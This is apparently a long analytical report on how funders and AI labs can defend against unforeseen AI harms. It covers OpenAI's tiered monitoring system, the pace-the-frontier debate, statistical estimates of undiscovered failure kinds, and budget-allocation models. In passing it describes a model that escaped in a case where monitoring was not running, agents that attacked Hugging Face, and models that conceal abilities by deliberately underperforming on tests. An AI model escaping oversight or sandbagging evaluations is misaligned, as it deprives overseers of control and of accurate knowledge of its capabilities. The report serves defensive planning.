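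OpenAI's new monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators, which examine what the model did and any reasoning it recorded. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a problem. If the alert is among the most serious, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Staff can therefore stop a group of agents before understanding what the agents are trying to do. In June, staff had traced suspicious activity to a hacking test and left it running.

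OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models being monitored. If generating the model's outputs during a set of training runs used $10 million of computing, monitoring them would cost about another $2 million. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* describes this as "a fifth of the machine", which is a little too broad because the figure leaves out the other computing that training needs and varies a good deal between workloads.

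The Next Web also reports that the monitoring was not running on the model that escaped in July. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous. The monitoring could therefore have caught a kind of attack nobody had named, but only where OpenAI had chosen to run it. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

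Taking a dangerous skill away from a model also takes it away from defenders. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its restrictions on Astra will stop some agencies and businesses from using it to find and fix their own weaknesses. Isolation and monitoring take money and staff time, but they leave the skill available to defenders.

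Other general measures help after a defence has failed. Incident reporting warns other organisations about problems they had not foreseen, as when OpenAI's account of its break-in led Anthropic to find three of its own. Rapid repair limits how long any fault can do harm. Spare capacity keeps essential services going in the meantime. For example, a warehouse of food can feed a city for a week whether hackers, a strike or a flood has stopped the lorries.

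### Adapting to capabilities that have already spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a framework for these measures that separates controlling which AI capabilities people develop and obtain from reducing the harm once a capability exists and has spread. It compares the first approach to cutting carbon emissions and the second, which it calls adaptation, to building flood defences.

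Their account follows harm through five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Adaptation acts on the last three. For example, a criminal might use AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up their passwords. The company can make its staff's names and addresses harder to find (avoidance), train staff to recognise such emails (defence), or plant false documents on its servers so that stolen files are less useful (remedy).

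Bernardi and colleagues expect controlling capabilities to become less practical as costs fall. The computing needed to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, researchers estimated that 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A government that tried to control everyone able to reach a fixed level of capability would eventually have to supervise individual citizens. Open-weight models have since trailed closed ones by less than a year, which strengthens this argument.

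However, some adaptation measures protect only against particular threats. Bernardi and colleagues advise users of their framework to start from a specific use, harm or impact, and their examples are election manipulation, attacks on infrastructure and gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. Training staff to spot fraudulent emails does not protect a power station from a flaw in its software. Measures that act later in the chain from use to harm to impact usually cover more threats. Officials can rerun an election after forged videos, a hacked voter register or a fire at the counting centre, if somebody realises the first result was unsound.

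Bernardi and colleagues also treat resilience as a society's capacity to keep adapting, so a government would need people who can recognise a new problem and organise a response. That capacity seems more useful against unknown threats than any fixed set of precautions, but it is harder to buy or inspect. The framework is mainly an aid to thinking. They make no claim about how well their suggested measures would work, so a funder would need trials or exercises to find out.

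### Slowing the frontier

All of this takes time, and the most general measure would be to slow AI development. Delaying more capable models postpones every danger that depends on them, including those nobody has thought of.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They argued that society might need "the option to buy time" if AI systems begin to automate AI research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask for a slowdown to begin.

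Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and had signed the July statement, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and said companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading AI company, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make models behave as intended. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for such research to reveal much.

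That use of the time would help with misbehaving models, including in ways nobody has predicted, but it would do much less to protect courts or food supplies from people who misuse AI. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wanted the time to let society "harden" against the new capabilities, as Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. This is close to what Bernardi and colleagues mean by adaptation. A year's delay would add little general protection unless people used the year to build it.

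Delays can also be shorter than they sound. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that included a limit on how fast AI systems could improve their successors. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimated what this and two voluntary steps by Anthropic would achieve.

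| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days for all new models | About 2 months until AI can fully automate AI research |
| Waiting period of 14 days, if kept up throughout | About 2 weeks until the same point |
| Starting one large training run 6 weeks late | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |

These are medians from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the last is slightly too low. But the run that starts six weeks late is a warning against counting the length of a pause as time gained, because other research continues meanwhile. Lifland believes very low risk would require many years of slowdown and an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate from there.

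Others object to who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that AI companies should not design their own supervision. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because the law requires it and regulators can impose heavy fines. Without that power, evaluators who earn a fraction of what the company employees beside them earn may end up applying for jobs at the companies they watch. Amodei's November proposals would partly address this by making the evaluators a legal requirement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the voluntary commitments but reports that companies were not giving evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets.

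Verification may be even harder between countries. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that the 1963 nuclear test ban did not cover underground tests, which other countries could not detect from a distance. A satellite can count missiles, but a data centre training the next model looks much like one answering users' questions. Neither the US nor the Chinese government seemed eager for a slowdown in September. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected one because "whoever wins AI wins", while China's Global Times saw the idea as a plan to hold China back.

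Slowing down has drawbacks even if everyone complies. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, people whom AI would have saved will die in each year of delay. Defenders would also wait longer for better tools. And if only the leading companies slowed down, developers of open-weight models might catch up, leaving defenders less time between a capability's first appearance and its spread. Danny Sawyer of Google signed the July statement because he preferred a plan to a panicked response, but The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that he considers pacing extremely difficult and thinks it could do more harm than good.

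### What would get past each defence

Every general defence rests on some assumption about the threat, even if the assumption is much looser than a name.

| Defence | What it assumes | What would escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Wastewater sequencing | The threat has genetic material that machines can read, and it reaches the sewers | A nerve agent, or probably a mirror bacterium, whose reversed DNA ordinary sequencing enzymes could not read |
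| Respirators | The threat travels through the air and people know when to protect themselves | A virus that spreads through sex or blood |
| Limited permissions | The harm requires access that the agent doesn't need for its job | A bookkeeping agent that has to make payments and sends them to the wrong people |
| Isolated tests | The danger comes from a model that someone is testing | A criminal's own copy of an open-weight model |
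| Monitoring for break-ins, theft and sabotage | Harmful conduct looks like one of these | A chatbot that encourages a user's delusions over several months |
| Incident reporting | Someone notices an early case and others have time to react | An attack on every target in the same hour |
| Backups and rapid repair | People discover the damage while a good copy still exists | Small changes to court records over years, until every backup contains them |
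| Spare capacity | The reserve doesn't share the weakness of the thing it replaces | A flaw in software that runs both the main pumps and the spare ones |
| Slowing development | The danger comes from models that don't exist yet | A new use for a model that thousands of people have already downloaded |

Combining several of these defences would leave fewer gaps than using any one alone. Backups might not protect against slow corruption of court records, for example, but a clerk with limited permissions could change only a few records, and an office with signed paper copies could find the differences.

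General defences are often weaker against any particular threat, but their breadth may make up for this. Suppose a virus accounts for 2% of the expected deaths from future pandemics, and a vaccine would prevent 90% of those deaths. The vaccine would then prevent 1.8% of the total. If airborne diseases accounted for half the total, respirators that prevented only 10% of those deaths would prevent 5% of the total. The vaccine would prevent more than the respirators, 9%, if the virus accounted for 10% of expected deaths, and nobody knows these shares with any confidence.

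It can also be hard to find people who will argue for funding general protection. Patients and manufacturers will campaign for a vaccine against a disease they can name. A hospital manager who pays for spare equipment can point only to a room of unused machines, and a successful year looks the same as one in which the equipment was unnecessary. Bernardi and colleagues observed in 2024 that work on the risks of more advanced AI focused mainly on controlling capabilities and much less on adaptation. OpenAI extended its monitoring only after a break-in made the need obvious.

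A defence is more likely to survive budget cuts if people also use it for routine problems. The NAO offers its sequencing data as a supplement to routine tracking of known viruses, so health departments have a reason to want it even in years without a new pandemic. Routine use also tests a defence. An office that restores a backup every few months because somebody deleted the wrong folder will know whether its backups work before anyone attacks it.

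## Estimating what is undiscovered and dividing the effort

A funder choosing among work on known dangers, a search for unlisted ones, and general protection would like to know how many dangers are left to find. Alexander Steven Corbet had a similar question about butterflies in the early 1940s. He had spent two years trapping them in British Malaya, and he asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species he would catch in another two. Corbet had caught 118 species only once and 74 twice. From counts like these, Fisher estimated that he would catch about 75 new ones.

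Rarely caught species make such an estimate possible. If many species in the collection have turned up only once, the traps probably missed others by chance, but few are probably missing if nearly every species has turned up dozens of times.

### What the rare cases reveal

I. J. Good published a simple estimate of this kind in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing:

chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ f1 / N

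N is the number of cases so far, and f1 is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. The fraction f1/N estimates the chance that the next case will be of a new kind. To see why, suppose we take each case out of the record in turn and ask whether it would be new to someone who had seen only the others. It would be new if it was the only one of its kind, which is true of f1 of the N cases.

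Suppose an analyst has sorted 40 incidents in which AI systems did harm into 15 kinds. Eight kinds have happened once, four have happened twice, and the other three account for the remaining 24. The chance that the next incident is of a new kind is then about 8/40, or 20%.

A formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates how many kinds are still unseen, using f2, the number of kinds that have appeared exactly twice:

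unseen kinds ≈ f1² / (2 × f2)

In the example this gives 64/8, or 8 unseen kinds. Suppose that the rare kinds are all equally common and that each turns up once on average. Some will be missed by chance and others will turn up more than once. We should expect as many kinds to be missing as appear once, and half as many to appear twice. The example fits this pattern, with eight kinds seen once and four seen twice, so about eight should be missing. In practice some kinds are much rarer than others, and the rarest are the most likely to be missing, so the true number may be higher. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies these methods to machine learning, therefore calls Chao's figure a lower bound.

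*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied both estimates to fuzzing, a form of software testing in which a tool feeds a program millions of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Each input corresponds to a captured animal, and each path an input takes through the program's code corresponds to a species. In one trial on a widely used image library, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs after 12 hours and found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once. The chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about 7 in a million, or roughly one new path every minute and a half. After 24 hours, the chance had fallen to about 8 in 10 million, and the expected wait had grown to 15 minutes. The fuzzer had found no crashes, so a tester could reasonably have stopped.

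The estimated total was less steady. Chao's formula gave about 6,370 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24, but the fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of a week. The first estimate was too high, even though the formula is supposed to give a lower bound, and the second was too low. Both were within a fifth of the number found, which is quite good for an estimate that includes undiscovered paths.

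AI developers could use the same approach to decide when they have tested a model enough. But a developer who keeps checking the estimate and stops as soon as it looks low may just have been lucky. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure that holds with a chosen level of confidence however often the developer checks. The method is like betting that this chance is below some threshold. The gambler loses money whenever a new kind of failure appears and gains a little whenever none does, and only a large fortune counts as evidence that the chance is below the threshold.

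Li and colleagues tried this on records of real sessions with coding agents, in which another model had identified 538 kinds of failure. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%.

Forty incidents are too few to guarantee a precise estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that, whatever the true frequencies are, the error of the Good–Turing estimate is at most 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / N) with 95% confidence, where N is the number of incidents. With 40 incidents, this limit is about 83 percentage points, so it doesn't rule out any true chance from 0% to 100%. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 10,300 incidents. The real error is probably much smaller, but the 20% is at most a rough indication.

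### Incidents are harder to sort than butterflies

Biologists largely agree on whether two butterflies belong to the same species, but analysts have no such agreement on whether two AI incidents are of the same kind. One analyst might count two thefts of hospital records as the same kind, while another separates them because one thief guessed a password and the other tricked an employee. The table shows how much this choice matters for the same 40 incidents.

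| How the analyst sorts them | Kinds seen | f1 | f2 | Chance of a new kind | Unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 15 | 8 | 4 | 20% | 8 |
| Merges four one-off incidents into the common kinds | 11 | 4 | 4 | 10% | 2 |
| Splits two of the pairs into separate kinds | 17 | 12 | 2 | 30% | 36 |

Splitting two pairs raises the estimated number of unseen kinds from 8 to 36, although nothing in the world has changed. There may also be no true number for Chao's method to estimate. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that modern software in use always contains more vulnerabilities to find. If the same is true of ways to harm a society, it makes no sense to count those still undiscovered, although the chance of encountering a new one next month could still be small.

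The estimate also depends on how people collect incidents. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies f1/N to reports from people who try software before its release. The method requires a record of how many users met each defect, which a curated list with one entry per defect does not provide. Someone who compiles AI incidents may well record the first example of a new scam and ignore the next fifty. If every kind of incident appears only once as a result, the formula gives a 100% chance that the next incident will be of a new kind.

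Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas present f1/N as a cautious estimate because it overstates the risk on average. But in their simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, a developer who relied on a single estimate would have underestimated the risk in about 47% of trials.

Future failures may also stop resembling past ones. Li and colleagues' method works because, for a fixed system and a fixed mix of tasks, the chance of a new kind of failure can only fall as testers see more. They point out that if the chance could change arbitrarily from one case to the next, earlier cases would give no information about later ones. Attackers change their methods when defenders block them, and each new model can do things that the last one could not. Even Böhme's fuzzer, which adjusts its inputs according to what it has found, departed from his forecast. Ten minutes into a trial, he predicted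 that it would cover 71.7% of the program's statements five minutes later, but it covered 83.3%.

Finally, these estimates don't account for severity, so a chatbot's rude reply and an engineered pandemic each count as one incident. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas note that ten defects behind an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. f1/N accounts for this difference because it weights each defect by how many people encounter it, but not for how badly each person is hurt. Li and colleagues accept that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

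The estimates are therefore of little use for calculating how much catastrophic risk is unlisted. They are more useful to a team deciding whether to continue one search in one setting. If a team that attacks a company's agents finds twelve new kinds of failure in its first month and one in its fourth, a fifth month of the same work will probably find little. That is evidence about how much a search achieves for the money spent on it, which matters a great deal when dividing a budget.

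### Dividing ten million euros

Suppose a funder has €10 million, gives x million to known dangers and spends the rest on unknown ones. Let K and U be the expected harm from known and unknown dangers if nobody spends anything, and let a and b describe how quickly money reduces each. A simple model is:

harm left = K × e^(−ax) + U × e^(−b(10 − x))

Each million spent on either side removes a fixed fraction of that side's remaining harm, so the first million prevents the most. All the values that follow are invented. If K = 60, U = 40, a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, each million removes about 26% of the remaining harm from known dangers, but only about 10% of that from unknown ones.

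The best split makes the last euro on each side prevent the same amount of harm. If it did not, the funder could do better by moving a euro across. This condition gives:

x = (ln(aK / bU) + 10b) / (a + b)

With these values, x is about 6.3, so known dangers get about €6.3 million and unknown ones get about €3.7 million. Spending initially prevents harm at a rate of 18 units per €1 million on known dangers and 4 on unknown ones, so the first €5 million should all go to known dangers. At that point the two rates are equal, and the funder should give about a quarter of any further money to known dangers and the rest to unknown ones. The share for unknown dangers therefore grows with the budget, from nothing at €5 million to more than half at €20 million.

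| K | U | a | b | Best x (€ million) | Harm left at best split | Harm left at even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 6.3 | 36.7 | 37.6 |
| 40 | 60 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.2 | 44.9 | 45.3 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 10 | 43.0 | 49.6 |
| 40 | 60 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 7.8 | 61.3 | 63.2 |

Swapping the sizes of the two dangers shifts about €2 million between them. Making work on unknown dangers five times less effective shifts almost €4 million and leaves that work with no funding. In the last row, unknown dangers are 50% larger than known ones but get barely a fifth of the money. How much spending reduces a danger can therefore matter more than how large the danger is. Proof that most of the risk is unlisted doesn't justify spending on it without evidence that the spending would help.

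The table also suggests that people can argue too long about the exact share. In the first row, an even split leaves less than one unit more harm than the best split. Learning whether b is closer to 0.1 or to 0.02 would be much more valuable, and a modest trial search might show which.

The best split also depends on what other funders have already spent. Suppose they have put €10 million into known dangers and nothing into unknown ones, with the values in the first row. Further spending on known dangers would then prevent only 0.9 units of harm per million euros, compared with 4 for unknown ones. A new funder with €10 million should give all of it to unknown dangers, although a sole funder would have started with known ones. People may therefore disagree about priorities only because they have different beliefs about what others are funding.

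The smooth curves are a simplification, and real searches may not follow them. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the discovery rate of software flaws as a quick initial fall followed by a very long tail. In its simulation, the simplest kind of fuzzer stopped finding flaws after a few months, while three other approaches were still finding them ten years later. More creative approaches found more in the end, even when they were slower. If searches for unlisted threats are similar, b depends heavily on whom the funder hires, and doubling the budget of an unimaginative team would achieve little.

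### What a successful search is worth

The model treats the sets of known and unknown dangers as fixed, but a successful search makes an unknown danger known, and spending may then reduce it as quickly as any other known danger.

To include this, let b stand only for general protection, and suppose the funder can pay €1 million for a search before dividing the other €9 million. If the search succeeds, it identifies a danger responsible for 10 of the 40 units of unknown harm. The funder then faces K = 70 and U = 30, and the best split of the remaining money leaves 33.1 units. If the search fails, the best split leaves 39.6 units. Without a search, the figure was 36.7. The search is worth paying for if its chance of success is above about 45%.

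That threshold depends entirely on the invented values, and a larger danger or a cheaper search would lower it. The same method applies to any piece of research. The value of information is the harm people can expect to avoid by acting on what they learn, minus the cost of learning it. A finding has no value in this sense if everyone would act the same way without it. Another trial of biological uplift is worth a lot if a company might delay a release because of the result, but very little if the company will restrict the model anyway.

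Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, apply similar reasoning to tests of AI models. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and treat a test result as a lower limit on how dangerous a model is. In their model, the chance of noticing that a system has passed a threshold depends on how sensitive the tests are between that threshold and the system's true level. If no tests cover that range, the chance is zero, however good the tests are below it. They conclude that evaluators should balance tests close to what current models can do with tests for more severe dangers, to keep estimates accurate while limiting the delay in noticing a large jump.

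This advice is sensible for a known domain such as hacking but less helpful for unlisted dangers, which have no place on the scale. Bova and colleagues also warn that competition between AI companies can stop people from acting on a good estimate, which would remove most of its value. A funder who pays for a search should therefore find out beforehand who will receive the results and whether they have the authority to act on them.

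### Choosing without probabilities

All of this requires estimating how large the unknown dangers are and how well money reduces them, which a funder may reasonably feel unable to do. Minimax regret lets the funder choose without assigning probabilities. For each situation that might be true, the funder works out each split's regret, which is how much worse it would be than the best split for that situation. The funder then chooses the split whose largest regret is smallest.

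Suppose K = 60, U = 40 and a = 0.3, as before, but the funder knows only that work on unknown dangers is either fairly effective (b = 0.1) or nearly useless (b = 0.02).

| Money for known dangers (€ million) | Regret if b = 0.1 | Regret if b = 0.02 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 | 0 | 6.3 |
| 7.75 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 6.3 | 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 0 | 38.0 | 49.8 | 49.8 |

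Under the rule, the funder would give about €7.75 million to known dangers and €2.25 million to unknown ones. This split does almost as well as possible whichever situation turns out to be true, which is a good argument for spending something on both when nobody knows how well a search will work.

But the answer depends on which situations the funder includes. If the funder adds a third, in which unknown dangers are ten times as large (U = 400) and work on them is fairly effective, the recommended sum for known dangers falls from €7.75 million to about €3 million. Because the rule doesn't use probabilities, this would happen even if the third situation had a one-in-a-billion chance. Anyone who can imagine a bad enough unknown danger can therefore move most of the money, which was Schneier's objection to worst-case thinking. So the funder still has to judge which situations are likely enough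 to consider before applying the rule.

### Who is best placed to do the work

The best way to divide effort differs between organizations because they are good at different things. AI companies have the unreleased models, the records of what users do and the power to change a product within days. OpenAI can probably reduce the risk that its agents escape a test more easily than anyone else can, but it has no such advantage in finding weak points in ports or courts.

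Governments have classified intelligence, can require a power company to open its systems to inspection, and can pay for work too large for a charity. Independent researchers can study dangers that no company gains from publicising, but they often lack access to the newest models. A university team without that access might learn more by spending €1 million on interviews with port managers than on testing models' hacking skill.

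Independent research is especially valuable when a company would prefer not to find something. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, note that developers can have a reason to understate what their models can do to satisfy regulators. They suggest that governments encourage companies to give outside researchers access before release and to waive the cost for those who can't afford it.

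### What researchers said in 2025

O'Brien and colleagues also asked researchers what they would fund. Between December 2024 and March 2025, they invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical areas of research on making AI reliable and secure, and only 53 did. Roughly half were academics, and most of the others worked in industry or for non-profits. Each chose the fields they knew and rated the areas within them from 1 to 5 on two questions: whether solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage), and whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

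The survey scored each area out of 25 by multiplying its two average ratings. The budget model calculates its starting rates similarly, by multiplying the size of a danger by how well money reduces it.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score | People rating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which capabilities will emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| Evaluations for CBRN weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
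| Evaluations of hacking skill | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| Detecting unmeasured or latent capabilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |
| Measuring how groups of AI agents behave | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 | 7 |
| Security of groups of AI agents | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 | 6–7 |
| Controlling access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |

Tests for weapons and hacking score higher than the search for unmeasured capabilities, but the difference is too small to be a reliable reason to favour known dangers. Three people rated CBRN evaluations, and if one of them had marked tractability a single point lower, the score would have been 18.67, almost the same as for unmeasured capabilities. The raters also chose their own fields, and people tend to think well of their own field. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional and as one piece of evidence among many.

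The area called "unmeasured or latent capabilities" is also narrower than its name suggests, covering harmful abilities hidden inside a model, including those the model conceals by deliberately doing badly on a test. One respondent thought that researchers might detect abilities they already suspected, but that unexpected ones could be much harder to find. The survey left out governance and social factors and concentrated on the model and its immediate surroundings, so nothing on its list corresponds to a search for weak points in food distribution. Respondents also suggested 16 research directions beyond the 105 listed, so the list was incomplete.

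More than a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, researchers in the survey rated interactions between agents among the most promising areas to fund. Every area in that category came in the top 30. This is some evidence that specialists can identify a neglected danger before it causes an incident, though the survey doesn't show that any of them expected an attack of that kind.

Controlling access to models scored low overall. Respondents gave it one of the highest ratings for importance but doubted that $10 million would achieve much. They took a similar view of several other security measures that would work whatever an attacker wanted, such as protecting the hardware and software supply chain. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger programmes for these areas, lasting two to five years and perhaps paid for by governments. A small funder who followed the scores would leave such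 measures to someone else, and these measures might then get no money.

The survey also reports that Open Philanthropy had granted $25 million for tests of how well AI agents perform consequential real-world tasks. It planned to spend another $40 million across 21 research areas, two of which concerned models that fake good behaviour or hide dangerous abilities. An even split would have given those two areas about $3.8 million together, but the survey does not report how the money was to be divided.

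These sums are hard to divide between known and unknown dangers. A test of whether an agent can run a business for a week measures a general ability, and could reveal a danger in a field nobody was watching. The European tender is easier to classify because it was mostly for work on named risks. To compare spending properly, funders would have to record whether each grant was for work on a listed harm, a search for unlisted ones, or general protection.

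Bova and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues both thought that even tests for known dangers were underfunded. Bova and colleagues wrote in late 2024 that very little was being invested in such tests compared with the budgets for building more capable models. If so, spending on known dangers was still near the start of its curve, where each extra million prevents the most harm. A funder deciding in late 2026 would need newer figures, because governments and companies have since put more money into testing for weapons and hacking. The split that the budget model favors can reverse once others have paid for the first few million.
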